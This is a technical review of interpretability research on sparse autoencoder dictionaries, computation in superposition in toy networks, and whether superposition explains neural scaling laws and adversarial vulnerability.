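Researchers can test a language model's dictionary by training the dictionary twice from different random starting weights, since they cannot compare it with the true directions. If dictionaries recovered the network's own list of features, the two runs should agree except for the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

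One explanation for the disagreement between the two dictionaries is that many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, so there is little reason to treat any one of them as the features the network uses. Another is that the network has more features than either dictionary can hold, and each training run finds a different sample of them. The second explanation fits superposition well, but it needs independent evidence because it would account for almost any disagreement.

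A latent that appears in only one run is a weak candidate for L3. Recurrence makes it a stronger candidate but isn't proof, since two runs with the same sparsity penalty can both split or absorb the same feature. "From superposition to sparse codes" also cites evidence that dictionaries from different networks converge on similar concepts, so the instability is only partial.

### Dictionaries with random parts

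If a dictionary scores well because it has found the network's features, it should score much worse when its directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three controls. In the first, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trained only the other parameters. In the second, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above. In the third, they froze the encoder vectors eᵢ, which largely determine what each latent responds to.

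The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active latents at layer 12. The probing rows give the accuracy of a probe that predicts a concept from the best one or five latents, where guessing would average 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

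| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near its start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model describe each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second model use the description to predict which other texts would activate the latent. Predictions were 90% accurate for the trained dictionary and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

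These controls seriously weaken two kinds of evidence. A latent can have a convincing description even if its direction is not close to any feature of the network. The same is true of a latent that predicts a concept, because among over 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The results therefore count against inferring millions of stored features from millions of interpretable latents.

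These results do not show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones, because the paper's headline comparison takes the best control for each measure, and no single control matches the trained dictionary on all of them. Keeping a direction near its starting point also still lets it move a long way. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point allows a tilt of 37 degrees, which can give the direction a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any feature that training moves it towards. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 may well be enough to change what the model writes.

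The causal editing results are the strongest evidence in favor of trained dictionaries. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The trained dictionary scored 0.72, about 0.22 above that baseline, while fully random directions scored 0.56, only about 0.06 above it. At layer 19 the trained dictionary scored 0.51 and the frozen ones about 0.49, but these scores are all too close to 0.5 for the comparison to mean much.

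Even at layer 12, the edits do not reach L5 for individual latents. The procedure trains a mask that selects which latents to swap, so a successful edit shows that some *combination* of latents controls the fact. This may be why a dictionary with a frozen encoder still reached 0.64.

### Random networks and board games

Another control trains the dictionary as usual, but on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable latents even in these untrained transformers. A random transformer still turns different words into different activations, so a latent can respond consistently to a word or phrase even if the network computes nothing useful about it. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the network has learned.

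A better test uses properties that are not explicit in the input. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used the Othello model and a similar transformer trained on 16 million human chess games. Both models receive only lists of moves, so a latent for "there is a knight on f3" requires the network to track the board.

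The researchers looked for latents that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% reliability, then used the active ones to reconstruct the boards of 1,000 new games. They also measured *coverage*, which is how well the best single latent detects each property, averaged over all properties. The reconstruction and coverage scores both account for false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

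| Activations and method | Chess: reconstruction | Chess: coverage | Othello: reconstruction | Othello: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, dictionary | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Trained network, dictionary | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Trained network, linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.85 and 0.01 is strong evidence that these latents depend on something the chess model learned. The latents also tended to represent pieces relative to the player whose turn it was, for example "my king is pinned". Nanda and colleagues had found the same kind of representation for Othello by hand, and here it emerged without labels.

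The dictionaries captured much of the board, but not with one latent per property. Their coverage was only about half that of the probes, so most squares and pieces had no latent that tracked them accurately. Many latents presumably respond to common arrangements of several pieces, so each latent reveals part of the board. That would be an example of splitting in a setting where researchers know which simpler properties a probe can read. The result clearly reaches L1 and, for the board as a whole, comes close to L2, but it does not reach L3.

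### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even an imperfect list of features could be useful, so researchers have also compared dictionaries with simpler tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two tasks in Gemma 2 models: detecting whether a text contains a concept and steering the model to write about it. The concepts came from published descriptions of latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model rated the steered texts on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent, and a low rating on any of these lowered the overall score.

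Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference in means was one of the best methods for detection. It averages the activations of texts with the concept and those of texts without it, then subtracts one average from the other, and it needed only 144 labelled examples per concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. Korznikov and colleagues cite other disappointing results from 2025, including an update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative findings and gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

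These results concern usefulness and may even support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. Difference in means produces a single direction for each concept, so its success at detection suggests that many of the concepts have such a direction. The dictionary either lacked that direction or included it under a different description.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, investigated the descriptions. They labeled the latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", rather than having a language model label them. They matched each tag to latents that were active on posts with that tag and on few others, dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They also tuned the steering strength for each pair. Steering with these latents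 worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but not as well as prompting.

The update shows that some latents can steer a model's behaviour well when their labels are right. This is L5-type evidence for those latents, though again without a traced pathway. It doesn't overturn the earlier ranking, because the two studies chose their concepts differently. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and tried to steer towards each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they were supposed to discover features without it.

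Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. More importantly, the superposition hypothesis does not predict that a dictionary should control a model better than a prompt does. A network could store millions of features in overlapping directions and still be easiest to control with a prompt.

### Why a failed dictionary does not refute superposition

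Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in superposition, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and three of the four architectures still missed almost all of the directions. A dictionary's failure on a language model is therefore compatible with superposition. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, rather than a judgment of the method.

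Klindt and colleagues suggest that the encoder is part of the problem. It determines whether each latent is active using only one weighted sum and one ReLU, while the decoders in compressed sensing search for the sparsest explanation of the whole vector. "From superposition to sparse codes" cites a proof that such a simple encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and experiments in which more powerful encoders did better. The encoder's limits might also explain some of the disagreement between seeds.

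But this defence also makes superposition harder to test with dictionaries. If they can fail when superposition is present and produce surplus latents when it is absent, then neither outcome is a good test of it. The 12 million live latents found for Claude 3 Sonnet would be expected if the model stores a vast number of features, but they might also result from the dictionary recombining a smaller number.

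We can count properties more directly in the chess model because we know them in advance. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 properties, and the layer has only 512 dimensions. Pawns can never stand on the first or last row, which removes 32 properties and leaves 736. If linear probes can read nearly all of these accurately, the layer holds more readable properties than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

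Karvonen and colleagues did not set out to test this, and the figure needs careful interpretation. Many of the properties are very rare, and an average detection score of 0.98 does not mean that every feature was recovered within a fixed tolerance. The positions of pieces also constrain one another, so the layer may be able to pack them together as Prieto and colleagues' networks packed related words. Still, this kind of count depends on a list of properties fixed beforehand rather than on how many latents a researcher decides to train.

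## Whether networks compute more features than they have neurons

Probes and dictionaries test whether a layer *stores* a feature. A network also has to *compute* new features from the ones it has stored. For example, one layer might store "is in French" and "mentions a dog", and the next might compute whether both are true. If the two stored values are 0 or 1, a single neuron can do this, because ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Computation in superposition* is the claim that a layer can compute more non-linear functions like this one than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among them. A layer that can store many features may not be able to compute many, and the known limits on storage and computation are very different.

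### How many features a layer can store

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derived the limit on linear readouts mentioned earlier: the width must grow nearly with the square of k, the maximum number of features active at once. They assumed that each feature's value lies between −1 and 1, and required every reading to be within ε of the true value whenever at most k of the n features are active. They also proved that a width on the order of k² log n is enough.

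The construction gives each feature a random direction of length 1 and reads the feature along the same direction. If every two directions have an inner product smaller than ε/k, then k active features together cause an error smaller than ε. Inner products between random directions shrink like 1/√m, where m is the width, so the width must grow in proportion to k²/ε². Keeping every pair among n features below the bound adds a factor of log n. With the constants from the proof, a width of about 4k² ln(n)/ε² is enough. For a million features with ten active at once and an error below 0.5, that is about 22,000. This width would double with a trillion features, or quadruple with 20 of the million active at once.

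Garg and colleagues also proved that no choice of directions allows a much narrower layer. The width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) when n exceeds 5k³/ε². The proof uses a table of each readout's response to each feature. The values should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but a narrow layer can't achieve this. Some readout must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features, so at least k of them shift its output in the same direction. When those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

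In the proof, the direction used to read out a feature can differ from the direction along which the layer stores it. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which the two are almost perpendicular, so the direction a probe finds may not be the right one to add when steering.

For features that are 0 or 1, the limit also applies if each readout has a bias and an activation function. Garg and colleagues require the readout to succeed on every combination of features. The earlier one-dimensional example is consistent with this limit, because the ReLU decoder had a far lower average error than the linear one but still failed when both features were active.

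### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a much tighter limit for computing. They considered families of tasks in which a single network design must handle every task, with only the weights changing. In one family, the network outputs q new features, each the AND of two inputs, and the task specifies which pairs to use and in what order. In another, the network only has to put q features into a specified order.

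The weights have to encode which task the network performs. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 features, so specifying one ordering takes about 8,530 bits. For q features, it takes on the order of q log q bits. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must grow at least as fast as q log q. A network of width m can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. This limit holds even if only two inputs are active at once and the network may err on a fixed fraction, below half, of the relevant inputs.

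Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit. When at most two inputs are active, it computes any such list of q ANDs exactly, using on the order of √q log q neurons. Superposition therefore helps with computation, but far less than it helps with storage. Doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of features it can store for a fixed k, but only about quadruples the number it can compute.

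This limit applies to a family of tasks, and a network that performs only one of them may need fewer neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the fixed task of computing the AND of every pair of n inputs. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both input 3 and input 8, for example, gives an estimate of their AND. Other active inputs sometimes make these neurons fire, but if active inputs are rare, the average stays close to the correct answer.

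For a fixed k, this takes a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log n, or roughly as √n if the inputs are themselves in superposition. There are about n²/2 pairs, so Adler and Shavit's formula would give a much larger number of neurons for this task. The results are compatible because the all-pairs task never changes, so the weights do not have to encode which pairs to compute. The formulas also describe only very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the first case involves the eighth power of log n, which is already about 25 billion for a million inputs.

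### Random networks already make many functions readable

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable, even without training.

The readout for a pair of inputs compares two groups of neurons: those whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, and those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and no other input is active. The average activations are then:

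| Active inputs | Weights with the same sign | Weights with opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND of the two inputs. With finitely many neurons the averages are noisy, but the error shrinks roughly like 1/√m.

A probe that detects "French and mentions a dog" is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain a 2024 finding by Marks that probes on language models can detect the XOR of two arbitrary properties, meaning whether exactly one of them is present. They also advise caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders a model uses. To show that a network computes a function, rather than just making it readable to a probe, researchers have to look at what the network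 outputs or how later layers respond.

### Computing absolute values

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values passes the output test. Each feature would need two neurons if features didn't share them, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), but the hidden layer has fewer neurons than inputs. When the features are sparse, the network shares its neurons among them.

Shi and colleagues describe one way the network limits the resulting errors. A neuron that helps to compute one feature's output may also raise the output for an unrelated feature. Another neuron lowers that unrelated output by more than the error, making it negative, and a ReLU on the output sets it to zero.

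This is a small, trained example of computation in superposition, and the researchers chose its features. The ReLU on the output matters, because later experiments without one gave a different result.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

The network that started the dispute comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), where Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues trained it to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts. It had 100 input features, each of which took a value between −1 and 1 with probability 0.01 and was otherwise zero. For each feature f, the network had to output f + ReLU(f). A fixed random matrix first turned the inputs into a vector with 1,000 entries. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons added its output to this vector, and the transpose of the same matrix turned the sum into 100 outputs.

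The obvious strategy is to use one neuron for each of 50 features and ignore the ReLU of the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this baseline and treated all 100 features about equally. It therefore seemed to compute 100 non-linear functions with 50 neurons.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition. They suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than superposition should, but could not establish whether the two differed. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the all-pairs AND task, points out that the two are hard to tell apart in models with a hidden layer narrower than the input.

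### The hidden mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the network's advantage. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, so turning the inputs into a long vector and back does not return them exactly. Each output also picks up a little of the other inputs, and the 50 neurons are trained to correct for this. The neurons' real task is therefore to output

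ReLU(f) + Mf

where M is a 100 × 100 matrix that mixes each feature with small amounts of the others.

This equivalence let the researchers remove the mixing by setting M to zero. If the network were computing 100 ReLU functions, it should still have beaten the baseline, but for sparse inputs it did not. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately returned to the baseline. This ruled out that mixing merely helps training find a good solution that would also work without mixing. When they varied the size of M's entries, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03 and then rose again.

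A short calculation shows why sharing brings no benefit on the clean task. Set one feature to 1 and the others to 0, and suppose that the network treats all features alike and outputs a for the active one. Since only 50 neurons produce all 100 outputs, some of the signal must leak into the other 99. The squares of these leaks add up to at least a² on average, so the total squared error is at least

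(1 − a)² + a²

This is never below ½. The baseline makes an error of 1 for half the features and no error for the rest, so its average is also ½. The calculation ignores inputs with several active features, but it agrees with the experiment. It also shows that the output ReLU in the absolute-value model matters because it can remove leaks that this network cannot.

Mixing makes some combinations of features matter more than others. When all combinations matter equally, 50 neurons must miss half of the total. With mixing, they can reproduce the 50 combinations that M strengthens and leave out the 50 that it weakens. The trained neurons mostly read from and wrote to the directions of the 50 strengthened combinations. However, a network that does this also misses most of Mf when an input is negative. Favouring the strengthened combinations lowers the loss in proportion to the size of M's entries,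 while the errors on negative inputs raise it in proportion to the square of that size, so the loss should first fall and then rise as the entries grow. For a symmetric M, an idealised version of this calculation puts the lowest loss at an entry size of about 0.03, close to what Bhagat and colleagues found.

The inner product of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.032. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline there. They had probably unknowingly picked a setting where the mixing was about the right size to help.

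### What an incomplete explanation overturns

Bhagat and colleagues also tried to build the solution by hand. They split M into two smaller matrices, one of which had no negative entries, and used these as the network's weights. The resulting network beat the original baseline for a range of mixing sizes. Its loss rose and fell much like the trained network's but never got as low, and its weights were less sparse. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully work out how the trained network functions.

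This gap does not restore the original argument for computation in superposition, which relied on the trained network's lower loss. The experiments with M set to zero show that this advantage depends on the mixing, even if nobody can say exactly how the network uses it. The remaining gap might involve some sharing that helps only when mixing is present, but nobody has evidence for this.

Combinations of neurons contribute to each feature in the trained network, so the result does not show that each neuron handles only one feature. It also does not rule out that 50 neurons could compute 100 functions in superposition under other conditions. The comparison with the baseline is slightly unfair once mixing is present, because the baseline's loss of 0.0833 per feature applies only to the clean task, and the researchers did not work out how well the best one-neuron-per-feature solution would do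 with mixing. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs, with no error bars.

### A different loss produces a shared code

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 50 neurons and 100 features but removed the mixing, so that the network had to output exactly ReLU(f). They also raised the probability that a feature is active to 0.02. When trained to minimise squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the others. They then trained it to minimise the average fourth power of the error, and it computed all 100 about equally well.

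The fourth power punishes a few large errors much more than many small ones. If the leaks in the calculation above are spread evenly over the other 99 outputs, the loss becomes

(1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/99

This is lowest at a ≈ 0.82, where it is about 0.006, while ignoring half the features still gives ½. The calculation therefore predicts that the network will share its neurons and output about 82% of the correct value. The trained network's outputs had an average slope of 0.81. The researchers likewise explain that the slope is below 1 because smaller outputs mean smaller leaks. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the errors evenly, so the effect is not specific to the fourth power.

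Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each feature strongly activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons and slightly inhibits the rest, and each neuron is strongly activated by 10 to 12 features. The output weights are approximately a scaled version of the best linear inverse of the input weights, so each output depends mostly on the neurons that its feature activates.

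To test this, they took the activations that one feature produced and moved them onto another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with equally large sets of neurons, the second feature then had the largest output. So the choice of neurons identifies the feature, and the exact activations matter little. The test checks only which output is largest, not whether its value is right.

They also built networks from their description. In these networks, each input weight has one of two values, depending on whether the neuron belongs to the feature's set, and a third number scales the output.

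| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained | 1.00 |
| Three numbers, with the trained network's sets of neurons | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, with designed sets of five neurons that overlap as little as possible | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, with designed sets of five neurons without that precaution | 1.67 |
| Half the features computed, a constant output for the rest | about 26 |
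| Half the features computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |

The designed networks are particularly good evidence because the researchers chose the sets without using the trained weights, and the networks still worked almost as well. The remaining 12–13% of the loss comes from variation in the individual weights, which the researchers only partly understand. Neurons that belong to more sets have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But weights vary almost as much when every neuron belongs to the same number of sets.

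Whether this network computes 100 functions still depends on which errors count. The idealised shared code has a squared error of about 0.7 over all outputs, worse than the ½ from ignoring half the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's comparison of squared errors doesn't show this because it covers each feature only on inputs where that feature is positive, which leaves out leaks into inactive outputs. But many small leaks may be harmless in a larger network. In the idealised case, an active feature of value 1 gives an output of 0.82 and each leak is about 0.08, so a later layer could remove the leaks with a small negative bias and keep most of the signal.

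The shared code therefore seems to be a real case of computation in superposition, provided the network can tolerate or remove small errors. The three studies of this task share an author, Heimersheim, so they are not fully independent, but there is similar evidence from other work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study by Gibson that found similar codes in a network trained to identify which inputs are active. Shi and colleagues report that Adler and colleagues (2025) found signs of a shared routing scheme in networks trained on AND formulas.

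### What this leaves open for language models

The dispute shows that training sometimes finds a solution in which features share neurons, and that the choice of loss can determine which solution it finds. Language models are trained to predict the next word, and nobody knows which errors in a middle layer increase that loss the most. The failure under squared error is not good evidence that language models compute without superposition, because a language model has many later layers that could reduce interference between features, while the network in that experiment has none.

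There is some weak evidence that later layers correct small errors. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. Such correction would explain this result, but other mechanisms could too.

It is also unclear whether the toy results hold at larger scales. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons and found that its errors were again spread fairly evenly, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code. Every task in the dispute also uses independent features and requires the network to compute the same simple function of each one.

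The compound words that Gurnee and colleagues studied may be the closest thing to this in a real language model. Detecting "social security" requires something like an AND of two neighbouring words. But the study tested too few compound words to show that a layer computes more of them than it has neurons. Successfully probing for more of them would not be enough, because probes can read many ANDs even from random layers. Researchers would also have to show that later layers respond to those combinations.

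## Whether superposition explains scaling laws and adversarial examples

Researchers proposed superposition mainly to explain polysemantic neurons. It gains support if it also explains facts it was not designed to explain, especially if rival explanations would lead us to expect something else. Researchers have made this kind of argument about two phenomena. *Neural scaling laws* describe the regular way a model's prediction loss falls as the model grows. *Adversarial examples* are inputs with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network misclassify them.

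### Why overlap could make loss fall as 1/m

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model at many widths, with some features more frequent than others. Without superposition, a model of width m keeps only the m most frequent features, so its loss depends on how often the others appear. If the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss shrinks as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%.

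With strong superposition, every feature gets a direction and the loss comes from interference. The predicted rate follows in three steps:

1. A direction of length 1 has m coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared coordinate is 1/m. The inner product of two directions is the coordinate of one along the other. If the directions are spread out evenly, the squared overlap (wᵢ · wⱼ)² therefore averages about 1/m.
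2. Suppose only feature j is active, with a value of 1. The reading for feature i is then wrong by wᵢ · wⱼ, which gives a squared error of about 1/m.
3. If every error shrinks at this rate, so does the loss, and doubling the width halves it.

Arranging the directions more carefully cannot reduce the overlap much, because the average squared overlap among n directions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m.

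These steps leave out the total interference across features. With 10,240 features and a width of 100, about 10,000 squared errors of 0.01 add up to roughly 100, whereas a model that always output zero would have an error of only 1. As in the earlier toy models, the ReLU and negative biases remove most of this interference. Liu and colleagues argue that this filtering changes the size of the loss but not how fast it falls. A bias of about 1/√m, the size of a typical overlap, is enough to filter out most of the interference, and it adds about 1/m to the squared error of the active feature.

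The researchers did not solve the model exactly, so the prediction rests partly on simulations. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the loss fell with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. When frequencies fell steeply, with α above 1.5, the exponent was higher, at about 2(α − 1). They observed this rule but only partly explained it.

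### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the matching row of the output layer's weight matrix as its direction. These models have many more tokens than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Token frequencies had an α near 1, for which the toy model predicts that loss falls as 1/m. The researchers fitted

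L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that extra width cannot remove, partly because text is unpredictable. It had a separate value for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. A calculation from published results for the Chinchilla models, which an earlier study of scaling had trained, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are close to 1, although the first is more than two error margins below it. But the fit reveals little about the features inside these models. Tokens are convenient stand-ins for features because their directions can be read from the output layer, but a model presumably represents much more than tokens, and the study measured overlaps only in that layer. The average squared overlap there roughly followed 1/m, with a lot of noise. Random directions would give the same average, so this pattern is not evidence that interference limits the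 loss.

Wider models also tend to be deeper, and in these families the number of parameters grew roughly as m^2.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the layers that process the features. They suggest that this part of the loss falls at a similar rate when depth and width are well balanced, so an exponent near 1 could reflect both sources.

### Other explanations of scaling

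Liu and colleagues also review earlier explanations. In one group, larger models approximate the underlying function or data more finely, and the exponent depends on the structure of the data. In another, which includes a 2023 model by Michaud and colleagues, networks learn separate skills in order of importance, and the loss comes from skills they have not learned. This second explanation gives the same exponent, α − 1, as the toy model without superposition. If tokens were the skills, an α near 1 would mean that loss barely falls with width, but it falls faster than that. However, skills may have a different frequency pattern from tokens.

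An explanation based on averaging is harder to rule out. Song and colleagues (2024) proposed that many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors. Averaging over m such parts would also make the squared error fall in proportion to 1/m. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, while language models have too little. They may be right, but measuring the exponent can't distinguish the two explanations because both predict the same value.

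These accounts are compatible. Interference could cause most of the loss in the output layer while earlier layers lose accuracy because they approximate a function too coarsely. Researchers could test the accounts against each other by changing the statistics of the training data. At α = 2, the superposition toy model predicts an exponent of about 2, the skills account predicts 1, and the averaging account gives no reason to expect the exponent to change. Shi and colleagues also suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or feature statistics.

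Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, developed a version of the idea based on gradients. They asked how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. For a trained model, let J(x) be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They computed

G = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), F = √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ²)

F is large when the outputs respond strongly to the inputs and when different inputs affect the outputs in similar ways. The researchers call this "gradient superposition", but F does not measure the number of features.

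They trained small language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among the best shapes for each of 12 parameter budgets, the correlation between F and the loss was 0.97. These models differ in size, so anything that changes steadily with size might produce a similar correlation. Correlations within a single budget are more informative. They were at least 0.95 for budgets of 10 million parameters or more, but −0.19 at 1 million and −0.06 at 1.6 million.

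Sun and colleagues explain the correlation with a linear regression model in which fitting noise in the training data produces large coefficients, which raise both the prediction error and F. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not require features to share dimensions, so the correlation is weak evidence for superposition. The study also does not test the 1/m prediction, because it concerns how to shape a model of a given size.

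### How a small change can add up interference

Sparsity keeps interference low on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an input that is not sparse. Consider a layer of width 100 that stores 10,000 features, with typical overlaps of 0.1. Changing one other feature by 0.001 shifts the reading for a target feature by only 0.0001. But if the attacker raises every feature that overlaps positively with the target by 0.001 and lowers every feature that overlaps negatively by the same amount, the shifts add up to about 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a shift of about 0.01.

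More generally, if the changes to the feature values form a vector of length η, the largest shift they can cause through interference is

η √(Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²) ≈ η √(n/m)

In the example, η is 0.1 and √(n/m) is 10. The average error on ordinary inputs depends on 1/m, while the worst-case error depends on the number of features per dimension. This fits Elhage and colleagues' toy models, whose vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. That vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

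An older explanation of adversarial examples, from Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), is that networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output. The superposition explanation also relies on small changes adding up, but it includes a claim about which changes matter.

### A controlled test

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress this evidence into a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Because the researchers can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, they can check whether an attack has fooled the network without changing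 the true class.

Write w_c for the direction of class c. To make the network favour class b over class a, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_b − w_a)

If the directions were perpendicular, the attack would change the evidence only for classes a and b, but when they overlap, it also changes the evidence for classes that seem unrelated. Attacks found by a standard search method matched the predicted direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions.

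This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search follows the network's gradient, and in a linear network the formula is that gradient, whether or not the directions overlap. The experiments that changed the overlap are better evidence. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the width fixed at 5, accuracy under attack fell from 87% with 10 classes to 34% with 20. When the researchers kept one class perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for it.

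The zero arises because a linear network with enough width can solve this task exactly, so any change to the input that alters its answer also alters the correct one. A narrower network has to make some errors, and attacks find them. The result shows that compression can create adversarial examples, but a network that made errors for some other reason would have them too.

The experiments also suggest why attacks on one network often fool another. When the evidence was uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Superposition explains this well, since networks with the same overlaps have the same weaknesses.

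The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to sort images into ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had width 2, overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 at width 10, where the directions were nearly perpendicular. Yet accuracy under attack was almost as low at width 10 (13.8%) as at width 2 (11.5%), so overlap in this layer cannot explain most of the vulnerability at width 10. Overlap in earlier layers could still explain it, but the main experiments did not measure that. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

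### Does robustness mean fewer features?

If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network more robust might reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with *adversarial training*, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Making the features sparser raised both, so superposition and vulnerability seem to affect each other.

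Vulnerability to adversarial examples depended on more than the number of features. It dropped when the features formed opposite pairs, even though they shared dimensions. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

Nobody has a list of the features in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they can't be counted. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different degrees of robustness, and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions with less error. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the error might also fall because robust networks discard fine detail, so their activations vary in fewer ways and are easier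 to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

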